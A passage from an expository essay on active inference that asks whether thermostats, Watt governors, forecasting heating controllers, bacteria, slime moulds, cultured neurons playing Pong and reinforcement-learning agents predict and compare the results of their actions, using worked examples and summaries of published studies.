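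Other researchers keep the score and look for a better derivation. Nuijten and colleagues derive it from ordinary variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors", which make informative plans more probable from the outset. Kouw derives it as a special case of a rule that the agent must expect to gain at least a certain amount of information. Both derivations work, but each assumes a preference for information, roughly as Millidge and colleagues said would be necessary. This preference doesn't always improve performance. In a larger task, where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, Nuijten and colleagues' method and one of the methods without information terms both succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes.

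Offering an agent information it cannot act on tests which score it uses. On its last move, the agent chooses between two displays, each showing "left" or "right". One shows where the cheese was, and the other is random. The agent likes all the signals equally.

| Score | Informative display | Random display |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Expected cost alone | 1.61 | 1.61 |
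| Divergence between predicted and preferred observations | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Only an agent that uses expected free energy has a reason to prefer the informative display. It should become indifferent only when that display's signals have half the preferred probability, 0.10 instead of 0.20. The displays should be new to the agent so that the assessor can rule out a habit of seeking information that was useful in the past. An agent with no preference between the displays may still be an excellent planner.

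## Placing thermostats and Watt governors

Writers on agency have long disagreed about thermostats. Some count them as agents, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo report in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), while others say they only behave like agents. To place a thermostat on the scales, we need to ask only whether it predicts what would happen if it heated the room and if it didn't.

### One thermostat described twice

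Take a thermostat with a set point of 20°C whose sensor reads 18. To write it as a free-energy minimiser, suppose that its model expects the room to be at 20 with a variance of 1, and expects sensor errors that also have a variance of 1. With constants dropped, the free energy of an estimate μ of the room's temperature is

F = ½(18 − μ)² + ½(μ − 20)²

The first term penalises disagreement with the sensor, and the second disagreement with the set point. An estimate of 20 has a free energy of 2. The best estimate is 19, halfway between the reading and the set point, with a free energy of 1. As in the example of the heated room, only a different reading can lower it further. At the best estimate, free energy falls at a rate of 1 per degree as the reading rises, so following the gradient downward means heating.

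The same device also follows a plain feedback rule, in which heater power is half the gap between the set point and the reading:

| Reading | Best estimate | Free energy | Slope of free energy | Power under the feedback rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 19 | 19.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in sign, so both descriptions are correct. (An on-off thermostat uses only the sign of the slope.) The *Slate Star Codex* blog post *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* has a glossary for translating between them, in which "prediction" becomes "set point" and "prediction error" becomes "deviation from set point".

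The free-energy version does help a designer, because it derives the factor of one half, which the feedback rule includes without explanation, as 1 divided by the sum of the two variances. If someone fits a worse sensor with a variance of 3, the factor should drop to a quarter. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, makes the same case for PID control, a standard method that responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Deriving PID control from a probability model reveals assumptions that engineers usually leave implicit and suggests how to extend the method.

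It adds much less for someone classifying the device. If the sensor variance is 0.5 and the set-point variance is 1.5, the best estimate is 18.5. If the variances are swapped, it is 19.5. The heater runs at the same power in all three cases, so watching the thermostat cannot show which estimate it "has". Opening it doesn't help either, because it contains only a metal strip that bends with the temperature.

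### The Watt governor as active inference

A Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle carrying two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop and the valve reopens. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can regulate something without representing it. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) contrasts the governor with a computational solution, which would begin by measuring the flywheel's speed. The governor has no separate measuring step, because the arms rise and the valve closes in one movement.

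That makes it a hard case for a theory that describes regulation as inference, and Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, chose it for this reason. They start from ordinary mechanics. Let ψ be the angle of the arms, ψ₀ the angle at which the engine runs steadily, ω the engine's speed, I the flywheel's moment of inertia and k a constant relating the arms to the engine's torque. Close to the steady state,

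dω/dt = −sin(ψ₀) (k/I) (ψ − ψ₀)

so the engine slows when the arms are too high. They then write a generative model for an imagined agent that observes the angle and acts to keep it steady:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, x′ is its rate of change, and z and w are random errors. The parameter α is how quickly the model expects x to return to ψ₀. If μ and μ′ are the agent's estimates of x and x′, and π_z and π_w are the precisions (inverse variances) of the errors, the free energy is approximately

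F = ½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(π_z π_w)]

Perception lowers F by changing μ. Action lowers it by changing ψ, according to the rule

da/dt = −k_a (∂ψ/∂a) π_z (ψ − μ)

where a is the action, k_a is a learning rate and ∂ψ/∂a is the effect of the action on the angle.

This rule becomes the engine equation under two assumptions. The first is that α is very large, so the estimate μ reaches ψ₀ almost at once. The second is that π_z equals k/I, the learning rate is 1 and the effect of action is sin(ψ₀). The right-hand side is then −sin(ψ₀)(k/I)(ψ − ψ₀), the same as in the mechanical equation.

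The match is less impressive than it looks, because any positive value for the effect of action would give stable regulation, and Baltieri and colleagues say they chose sin(ψ₀) "for convenience". The first assumption is a bigger problem, because once μ equals ψ₀, the estimate no longer depends on what the governor senses. Shrinking the thermostat's set-point variance to zero would have the same effect, fixing its estimate at 20 even in a freezing room.

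The governor's "expected" angle, ψ₀, depends on the load that somebody has put on the engine, so it isn't a target built into the governor either. In the steady state, cos(ψ₀) equals the load divided by k. If the load rises from 0.5k to 0.6k, the arms settle at 53 degrees instead of 60, and the engine runs about 9 per cent slower. Baltieri and colleagues also remark that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

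### Whether the model belongs to the machine

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for this generative model inside a governor would be a category mistake. The error terms z and w express an observer's uncertainty, and the observer chose to make α large. Baltieri and colleagues compare the mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and computes the force to apply. Coulomb's law describes the electron's motion correctly, but the electron does no calculation.

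This is the instrumentalist reading, which treats generative models as tools that scientists use to describe a system. *Living models or life modelled?* (van Es, 2020) defends this reading for living things too. On the realist reading, at least some systems contain a generative model and use it. Baltieri and colleagues apply their caution to brains as well as governors, and suggest that people who find internal models there may be mistaking a feature of their description for a feature of the world.

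The governor supports only part of that conclusion. Like the coin sorter, it fits the equations without containing a model, but other systems may still contain one.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish "being" a model from "having" one, though they allow that the difference is a matter of degree. A governor is a model of its engine to an outside observer. They propose that we are justified in saying a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The governor fails this test because its generative model yields an equation that engineers already had.

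### What formal interpretations allow

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) shows that even if the model belongs to the observer, there are limits to what the observer can attribute to a system. The observer supplies a model of how hidden states produce inputs, and a map that pairs each physical state of the system with a belief. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief paired with that state is the one Bayes' rule would give.

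One of their examples is a counter that receives two signals, heads and tails, and stores only how many more heads than tails it has received. An observer can interpret the counter as working out which of two coins is producing the signals. If the observer assumes that the coins land heads two-thirds and one-third of the time, and that a count of zero means both coins are equally likely, a count of 3 means odds of 8 to 1 on the first coin. If the observer instead assumes rates of 90% and 10%, the same count means odds of 729 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the counter makes one more correct than the other.

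The thermostat's estimate of 19 also meets the condition, provided that in the model each reading comes from a new temperature scattered around 20. Real room temperatures don't vary this way, but the condition requires only that the beliefs be consistent, not that they be true.

Adding goals may not rule thermostats out. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require a system's actions to be the best available, given the beliefs and the goal that an observer attributes to it. But McGregor and colleagues prove, in a closely related framework, that every deterministic pattern of behaviour is the single best one for some combination of beliefs and goal. An observer can construct such a combination for a thermostat by attributing to it the belief that any departure from its usual behaviour would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an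 explanation would often be useful.

A later theorem concerns regulation in particular. According to Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment. A good regulator is one that, from some starting point, keeps things within acceptable limits indefinitely. Their thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose that the room gains a degree a minute with the heater on and loses one with it off, and that the thermostat switches off at 22 and on at 20. The room then cycles through four situations:

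| Heater | Temperatures in the cycle | "Belief" about the room |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20, 21 | It is at 20 or 21 |
| Off | 22, 21 | It is at 21 or 22 |

The thermostat's state carries some information about the room, and the belief attributed to it updates properly. If the heater is on and the next reading is 22, the thermostat switches to "off", and 22 is among the temperatures paired with "off". A doorstop also has a model under this theorem, but a trivial one, because it has a single state and its "belief" never changes. The thermostat has two beliefs, but both are about the room's current temperature, and neither includes how that temperature would change under the other heater setting.

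### Byrnes's objection

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes (2023) grants that a thermostat can be described as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true, but argues that this description makes the thermostat harder to understand. He asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, if the heater could switch on only once an hour, or if two thermostats shared a heater through an AND gate or an OR gate. People who think of the thermostat as a feedback system find these questions easy, and Byrnes bets that people who think in terms of active inference would struggle with them.

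Suppose two thermostats in the same room are set to 20 and 22, and a logic gate combines their signals to control one heater. With an AND gate, the heater runs only when both thermostats signal for heat, so the room settles at about 20. With an OR gate, it runs when either does, so the room settles at about 22. An obvious free-energy approach is to minimise the sum of the two thermostats' free energies, but this gives 21, which is wrong for both gates. A modeller can choose a different free energy that gives the right temperature, but only after working out that temperature from how the switches behave.

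Byrnes's deeper complaint is that the vocabulary hides the difference between a thermostat and a system that predicts in the ordinary sense. A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a different signal later, and a thermostat does not. If both count as predicting, people may overlook what is special about brains that build predictive models and use them to plan.

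*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that control theory becomes a very incomplete guide to systems that people grow or train, such as brains and neural networks, and that a general framework is valuable because it covers them all. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about thermostats. In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader objected that the same argument would count against Hamiltonian mechanics, which also applies to everything and can make simple systems look complicated. Byrnes replied that physicists keep running into Hamiltonian mechanics when they solve practical problems, and that nobody would say stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of" it, whereas people do say that organisms learn internal models in order to minimise free energy. Another reader defended the principle as a search for a precise definition of an agent, which could be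 worthwhile even if it never helped with practical tasks such as repairing a heater.

The reply also objects that Byrnes never defines explicit and implicit prediction, which is a little unfair given his description of the forecasting computer. More usefully, it separates the free energy principle, which it says covers only beliefs about the present, from active inference, which adds beliefs about the future and selects actions by expected free energy. This is close to the distinction between mere and adaptive active inference, and it partly meets Byrnes's demand for one.

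Byrnes draws the line elsewhere, because the forecasting computer, like a tide clock, has no actions to choose between. *What is computational neuroscience?*, a series of blog posts, describes the relevant sense of "prediction" as "if I do X, then Y will happen" and contrasts it with merely expecting a future signal.

### A controller that compares tomorrow's schedules

A heating controller with access to a weather forecast can make conditional predictions. Suppose that it can start the boiler at four in the morning or at six. Starting at four makes the house warm by seven at a high cost, whatever the weather. Starting at six is cheap, but leaves the house cold if there is a frost. Its preferred distribution gives a probability of 0.6 to a warm house at low cost, 0.3 to a warm house at high cost and 0.1 to a cold house. The expected costs, in nats, depend on the forecast:

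| Chance of frost | Start at four | Start at six |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| 70 per cent | 1.20 | 1.77 |

The controller waits until six in the first case and starts at four in the second. Engineers call this kind of planning model predictive control when the controller simulates several plans, carries out the start of the best one and then plans again. The survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) links it to active inference on the grounds that many classical planning algorithms can also be interpreted as inference. This controller's classification doesn't depend on that interpretation, because its memory contains the predicted result of each schedule, including the rejected one.

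The controller also passes the test that Seth and colleagues propose. If it has a model of the house and receives the information that the loft has lost its insulation, it should start heating earlier the next morning, before any room has become colder, which nobody would expect of a thermostat.

The controller is adaptive under the strict definition if it scores the schedules by expected free energy, but not if it counts only expected cost. If the house's temperature is its only clue to the weather, starting at six would also reveal whether there had been a frost. At a 70 per cent chance of frost, this information is worth 0.61 nats and lowers the score for starting at six from 1.77 to 1.15, just below the score for starting at four. A controller that minimises expected free energy would therefore risk a cold house partly to learn about the weather. An outdoor thermometer would remove this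 incentive by providing the information under either schedule. EcoNet, a simulated household-energy controller, uses expected free energy and so meets the strict definition.

Whichever score it uses, the controller has foresight without self-maintenance, like the grid control centre.

### Where each device falls

| Scale | Thermostat | Watt governor | Forecasting controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere, adaptive | Mere | Mere | Adaptive if it scores schedules by expected free energy; otherwise a planner outside the strict definition |
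| Minimal, hierarchical, counterfactual | Minimal | Minimal | Counterfactual |
| Ordinary, strange particles | Either, depending on its wiring | Neither, in the standard equations | Usually ordinary |
| Reactive, sentient, intentional | Reactive | Reactive | Sentient, or intentional if it also works backwards from a target |
| Bearing on its own survival | Little | Some, since a runaway engine could wreck it, but it rebuilds nothing | Little |

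The third row needs explaining. In the governor's equations, the engine affects the velocity of the arms, and the angle of the arms affects the engine. If the velocity is treated as the sensory state and the angle as the active state, as with Huygens's pendulums, no internal states remain. The typology that Friston and colleagues proposed therefore cannot classify the governor unless a modeller adds internal states. The forecasting controller predicts furthest ahead of the three, but it usually counts as ordinary because its program directly records the commands it sends to the boiler. It could qualify as strange if it had to infer from the room's temperature whether the boiler was on.

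Fairly small changes would move the thermostat up the scale. Adding a clock that learned when the room gets cold would make it hierarchical. To become counterfactual, the thermostat would have to predict the temperature with the heater on and with the heater off, then switch the heater according to the comparison. The governor would need new parts, such as a computer that simulated the engine at several valve settings and moved the valve to the best one.

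The forecasting controller could lose its place on the scale without any visible change in behaviour. If the manufacturer worked out the best schedule for every possible forecast and shipped the controller with only the resulting table, it would still start the boiler at the same times, given the same house and preferences. But it would no longer compare anything, and information about the missing insulation would not change what it does.

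## Placing bacteria and cultured neurons

Active inference researchers disagree about whether the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* selects actions by predicting their results. The dispute is about chemotaxis, which is movement guided by the concentration of a chemical. They disagree even though biologists know *E. coli* almost as well as an engineer knows a heating controller, which the engineer can open to look for the predicted result of each schedule.

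### How E. coli climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims by rotating several corkscrew-shaped filaments. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run". When some motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles", then sets off in a new direction it cannot control. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs lasted about 0.9 seconds on average and tumbles about 0.14 seconds. Runs up a gradient of an attractive chemical were longer, while runs down it were about as long as runs with no gradient.

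That difference is enough to bring the cell to food. Suppose a cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds toward food and 1 second away from it. One run each way brings the cell 10 micrometres closer and takes 2.78 seconds including two tumbles, so the cell approaches the food at about 3.6 micrometres a second.

To lengthen the right runs, the cell needs a short memory, which it stores in its receptors. When an attractant binds to the receptors, they inhibit an enzyme whose signal makes the motors reverse, so the run continues. Other enzymes then slowly add methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, which returns the signal to its usual level. Because the tags change more slowly than the attractant concentration, they reflect the concentration a few seconds earlier. In 1986 Segall, Block and Berg found that the cell in effect compares the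 last second with roughly the three seconds before it.

Both sides of that comparison are in the past. As biologists describe the pathway, nothing in it corresponds to the concentration the cell would encounter if it ran or if it tumbled.

### Conflicting verdicts

Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018) treat living things in general as adaptive, which would include *E. coli*. Kiverstein and colleagues repeat that living systems can sample among different options, and they use a simulation of chemotaxis as their model of adaptive active inference. But Corcoran and colleagues imagined a very similar creature and called it locked in the present. In their paper on strange particles, Friston and colleagues give chemotaxis as their example of responding in "a largely reflexive, homeostatic manner".

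*Born to act* (2025) classifies bacterial chemotaxis as reflexive active inference, which it contrasts with planning. It argues that bacteria cannot defer an action because signals from their receptors pass directly to the motor, and it calls chemotaxis an automatic movement that "needs no desire". "Directly" is a slight exaggeration, since the methyl groups bring a few seconds of history into the signal, but they add no prediction.

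Some of the disagreement comes from the word "model". *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (2024) describes a bacterium as a generative model with basic expectations that evolution has preset in its genome. A cell can be a model in this sense without modelling the results of its own movements. The paper also notes that an earlier computer simulation of chemotaxis as active inference left out the molecular mechanisms, which is a problem for anyone who wants to classify the cell based on a simulation.

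### A simulated bacterium that learns what its movements do

Kiverstein and colleagues rely on a simulation from Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*. At each step, the agent senses whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it faces. It can then run, which moves it forward one unit, or tumble, which points it in a random direction. It prefers a rising concentration. Its beliefs about what each action does start out random, and it revises them as it moves.

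Suppose the agent has learned that a run nearly always leaves the gradient as it was, that a tumble gives an even chance of facing up or down, and that its preferred distribution gives "rising" a probability of 0.9. The expected costs, in nats, are then:

| Concentration ahead | Chance of "rising" after a run | Chance of "rising" after a tumble | Cost of running | Cost of tumbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
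| Rising | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.20 |
| Falling | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.28 | 1.20 |

The agent runs in the first case and tumbles in the second, as a bacterium tends to, but it does so by comparing two predictions.

To find out how an agent should behave while it is still learning, Tschantz and colleagues compared four strategies, averaging over 300 learned models for each. In the tests, every agent used expected free energy whatever strategy it had learned with, so that any difference would come from the learned models. Each test started 400 units from the source and lasted 1,000 steps. The researchers counted an agent with 4,000 steps of learning as capable of some chemotaxis if it ended a test more than 50 units closer to the source.

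| Strategy while learning | What it values | Agents capable of some chemotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Food and information | All |
| Goal-directed | Food only | 64 per cent |
| Information-seeking | Information only | All |
| Random | Neither | All |

The goal-directed agents failed because of what the researchers call a "bad bootstrap". Suppose an agent facing up the gradient wrongly believes that a run has only a 0.4 chance of leaving it facing that way. Running then scores 1.42 and tumbling 1.20, where lower is better, so the agent tumbles and never makes the run that would correct its belief. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps did not help. An agent that also values information eventually escapes. In one example, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had so little left to learn about tumbling that running scored better. It then ran and soon corrected its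 belief.

Random movement also prevented the failure, so any exploration was enough in this small world. The agents that minimized expected free energy learned to find food in fewer steps. But their models were less accurate overall than those of the random and information-seeking agents, because they spent most of their time running up the gradient and learned mainly about that.

The simulated agent is adaptive by construction. It counts information about the effects of its actions but omits information about hidden states, and including that would not change the order of the scores in the example. Kiverstein and colleagues' description obscures the fact that the agent is adaptive. In the simulation, running and tumbling can each serve a pragmatic or exploratory purpose, but they present running as the pragmatic action and tumbling as the exploratory one. When the concentration is falling,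 tumbling is the better way to reach food, and for the misinformed agent, running was the informative move. They also stress that the agent uses changes in free energy as feedback on how well it is doing, but Corcoran and colleagues' minimal creature does much the same without comparing actions.

We can learn very little about real bacteria from the simulation. Tschantz and colleagues do not propose it as a biologically realistic account, although they cite some evidence that bacteria behave in model-based ways. Their agent senses the direction of the gradient, which *E. coli* has to infer from changes over time. The agent must also learn what running does, whereas *E. coli* inherits a working response. None of the four strategies was a fixed reflex, although an agent with the built-in rule "run if rising, tumble if falling" would have found the source without learning.

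Crossing the passages in the maze distinguished agents that plan from agents that act from habit, and a similar test could be used here. Suppose a geneticist rewires *E. coli* so that an attractant makes the motors reverse instead of keeping them turning in the same direction. If the known chemistry is complete, the cell will drift away from food for the rest of its life, because the methyl groups adjust the strength of the response but not its direction. By contrast, if the simulated agent's two actions are swapped, it will relearn what each one does and head for the source again.

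### Anticipation without comparison

A better argument for foresight in microbes comes from experiments in which they prepare for something that has not happened yet. As *E. coli* passes through the gut, it usually meets the sugar lactose before maltose. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell et al., 2009) reported that lactose also switches on genes for digesting maltose, while maltose does not switch on the genes for lactose. After about 500 generations in which lactose was not followed by maltose, the bacteria no longer switched on the maltose genes early.

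This is real anticipation, but a single cell need not weigh anything up. Suppose that making the maltose enzymes early uses one unit of energy and saves four if maltose arrives. Early production then saves energy on average whenever maltose follows lactose more than a quarter of the time. Natural selection can reach the same result as this calculation by favouring lineages with the right link between the genes. The cell inherits only the link. If maltose stops coming, a cell still prepares for it, and the response disappears over generations. A heating controller with a factory-set table of schedules likewise anticipates without weighing anything up.

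Slime moulds can come to anticipate regular events within one lifetime. In *Amoebae anticipate periodic events* (2008), Saigusa and colleagues exposed the slime mould *Physarum* to three spells of cool, dry air at regular intervals, and it crawled more slowly during each. They then kept the air warm and damp, and many of the moulds still slowed down when the next spell was due. The team reproduced the effect in a model with many internal rhythms of different periods, in which regular shocks synchronise the rhythms whose periods match the interval between shocks.

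The mould therefore resembles Corcoran and colleagues' hierarchical creature. It predicts when a shock will come, but it can slow down without predicting what would happen if it kept moving. An experimenter could test whether it makes that second kind of prediction by placing a damp shelter a short distance ahead, where the mould could reach it before the next shock only by moving at full speed. The mould would first have to learn about the shelter and the shocks separately. If it then sped up the first time it faced both together, the rule "slow down when a shock is due" could not explain its behaviour.

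### Neurons that learned Pong

Cultured neurons are harder to place than bacteria, because they can change their connections within minutes and nobody knows exactly what they compute. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connects neurons grown on a chip to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The chip can both stimulate the neurons and record from them. Each chip received about 800,000 cells from the brains of mouse embryos or, in most of the human cultures, about a million cells grown from stem cells.

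Eight electrodes stimulated the culture, and the place and rate of stimulation encoded the ball's position. Activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, the culture received a brief, regular burst across all electrodes. After a miss, it received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction. The researchers predicted from the free energy principle that the culture would learn to hit the ball because it would come to avoid whatever led to unpredictable input.

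They analysed 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of each with the rest of a 20-minute game:

| Group | Sessions | Did rallies lengthen? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes (t = 6.15) |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes (t = 10.44) |
| Chip with growth medium but no cells | 80 | No |
| Neurons that controlled the paddle but received no information | 42 | No |
| Computer simulation driven by random noise | 38 | No |

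Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size of 0.6 standard deviations for the mouse cultures and 0.9 for the human ones. These effects are fairly large, but they measure how consistent the improvement was, not how well the cultures played. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they are not independent tests. The human cultures also began by playing worse than the chips without cells, so part of their gain only brought them up to that level. By the end, though, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than every control group.

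A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Rallies lengthened over time only with the full feedback. Cultures that got silence after a miss improved less clearly but still did better than cultures for which the ball bounced and play went on. Information about the ball's position was therefore not enough to lengthen rallies.

The recordings only partly fit the theory. Kagan and colleagues used the disorder of the neurons' firing to stand in for surprise. As they expected, this disorder rose after unpredictable stimulation, but it rose even higher after silence, from which the cultures learned less. They call their results supportive but "not conclusive", and concede that minimising average surprise may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour.

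### Learning by being disturbed

Cultured neurons could improve at Pong without predicting what the paddle will do. Kagan and colleagues suggest that predictable stimulation may stabilise connections between neurons while unpredictable stimulation disrupts them. Ross Ashby's homeostat, a machine he built in the 1940s, worked on this principle. It switched to new settings whenever its variables went outside their limits, and otherwise kept the settings it had.

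Suppose a culture can settle into ten patterns of activity. One of them returns the ball 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. The culture keeps its pattern after a hit and switches to one of the ten at random after a miss. If it switched at random after every ball, it would return 26 per cent of them. With the feedback, it spends about 31 per cent of its time in the good pattern and returns about 38 per cent of balls. It improves without predicting anything, and the only reward for a hit is that its pattern is left undisturbed.

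This toy culture would also fail to improve if misses had no effect, and it would retain no learning from one day to the next, since any later disturbance would move it out of the successful pattern. Similarly, Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning between sessions in the real cultures, and the neurons seemed to relearn the game each time. This does not prove that the cultures work like a homeostat, but an assessor has to rule out that possibility before calling them planners.

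However, Kagan and colleagues remark in a video caption that after a hit the paddle often moves to where the ball will return, even before the ball has reached the back wall. If measurements across many games confirmed this, the cultures would be anticipating the ball. Like the slime mould, they could do so without comparing one movement of the paddle with another.

A more direct test would be to swap the "up" and "down" regions mid-game. A homeostat would have to search for a new pattern through repeated misses, whereas a system that predicted the effect of each movement could correct itself soon after the paddle went the wrong way. Another useful control would be to replay the stimulation recorded from one culture's game to a second culture, which would receive the same input but have no influence over it. Kagan and colleagues recommend future experiments with stimulation "decoupled from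 the environment", and acknowledge that the stimulation pattern differed between their conditions.

### Simulating the culture

In their 2023 paper separating reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour, Friston and colleagues tried to explain the result by building an agent that learns Pong through active inference. The agent sensed the court as a grid of five by six squares, each either on or off. Its model of the world contained a repeating sequence of 40 hidden states and something else that could be moved left or right or kept still. The model did not specify what any of these states looked like or that the agent controlled a paddle. Whenever the agent missed the ball, all 30 squares showed random input.

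After 512 steps, the agent had learned that some states lead to unpredictable input, and it chose actions that avoided them, which made it look as though it was trying to play. It struggled on a harder court of eight by four squares. A version with the intended state "paddle meets ball" mastered that court in less than three minutes of simulated play. Friston and colleagues infer that real cultures may show sentient behaviour, in their technical sense of planning by predicted consequences, but not intentional behaviour.

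They argue that reinforcement learning cannot explain the cultures' performance, because nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding. But even without reward, the cultures might not be planning, since a homeostat needs no reward either. The simulation shows that an agent built to compare actions can learn a small game of Pong from unpredictable feedback. To show that the neurons also compare actions, the simulation would have to predict something about their play that a model of a homeostat would not, such as how fast they recover when the controls change.

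### The dispute over "sentient"

Kagan and colleagues wrote that their neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty researchers objected in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), and defended the negative reaction among scientists as legitimate. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2022 called the work "super cool" but described what the cultures did as "simple" circuit responses.

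Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" to be deflationary. Their original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In the reply, they compare the term to "surprise" and "belief", which also have narrow technical meanings in this field, and propose that papers include glossaries. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* instead avoids the word, because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

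A bacterium that adjusts its receptors arguably meets Kagan and colleagues' definition of sentience, but it would have to plan to meet the one used in the later simulations of Pong. Kagan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that neurons in a dish meet the first definition, but it does not show that they meet the second.

### From Pong to Doom

Later work has concentrated on performance. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares how much DishBrain cultures and deep reinforcement learning algorithms learn from a limited amount of play. The comparison matters for anyone who hopes to compute with living cells, but it is less relevant to classification, because a system with no model of its actions can learn faster than a planner if the task suits it.

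By early 2026 researchers had also connected neurons on a chip to the far more complicated game Doom. In a blog post on these experiments, Yalın (2026) asks "who was playing?" For Doom, this is partly an engineering question. A few dozen electrodes cannot carry the picture on the screen, so artificial neural networks convert the game into stimulation and the neurons' firing into button presses. If those networks are also trained, they may do much of the learning. One can test this by replacing the cells with random noise or a recording of earlier activity and measuring how much worse the combined system plays. As with the route planner and its driver, the system's placement may depend on whether the software counts as part of it.

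### Staying alive and planning

Mutants of *E. coli* that cannot perform chemotaxis still grow normally in a well-stirred broth, where food comes to them. They can therefore maintain themselves without the behaviour that looks most like planning.

| System | Does its own activity rebuild it? | Does it anticipate? | Does it compare actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* following a gradient | Yes | No, it compares two stretches of the past | No evidence |
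| *E. coli* preparing for maltose | Yes | Yes, through an inherited link | No evidence |
| Slime mould expecting a shock | Yes | Yes, through learned timing | No evidence |
| Tschantz and colleagues' simulated agent | No | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Neurons playing Pong | Yes, cell by cell | Possibly | Untested |

On Corcoran and colleagues' scale, *E. coli* following a gradient is minimal and the slime mould is close to hierarchical. The cultured neurons are harder to place, and they have less at stake in the game than a hungry bacterium has in following a gradient. Each neuron rebuilds itself as other cells do, but people supply the nutrients and keep the culture warm. If the culture misses every ball, it receives more noise, but people still change its medium on schedule.

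## Placing reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and its environment returns a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use this method to train systems as different as a small table of numbers and a language model, so we cannot tell from this training alone whether an agent compares the predicted results of its actions.

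### Stored values and learned models

A model-free agent learns which actions pay without learning where they lead. In Q-learning, the standard example, the agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. The entry is the total reward it expects after taking that action there. After each step, the agent moves the entry part of the way towards what it has just found:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

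Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available in s′, α is the learning rate and γ is the weight given to later reward. The agent takes the action with the highest entry for its current state. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the entries.

A model-based agent learns which state each action leads to and what reward it finds there, and then simulates its options. Suppose a robot at a fork has learned that going left, to depot A, is worth 10 and going right, to depot B, is worth 4. Someone carries it to depot A until it learns that the depot now pays nothing, then returns it to the fork. A model-based robot goes right at once. A Q-learning robot still has an entry of 10 for "left". With a learning rate of 0.5, it makes two wasted trips, which lower the entry to 5 and then 2.5, before it turns right. (This is the devaluation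 test in another setting.)

### The claim that reinforcement learning is reactive

In their 2023 paper, Friston and colleagues class model-free learners as reactive, which is plainly right for a lookup table. But they contradict themselves when they claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour at all. They accept that model-based reinforcement learning selects actions "after simulating possible futures", which is how they define sentient behaviour.

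There is little difference between specifying goals as rewards, as reinforcement learning does, and having an intended state, as an intentional agent does, though they could still draw that distinction. A reward of 1 for reaching the intended state and 0 everywhere else specifies the same goal, and working backwards from a goal is an old way of maximising reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020), which Friston co-wrote, traces the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess and shows that an agent must plan in this way, or an equivalent one, to get the most reward.

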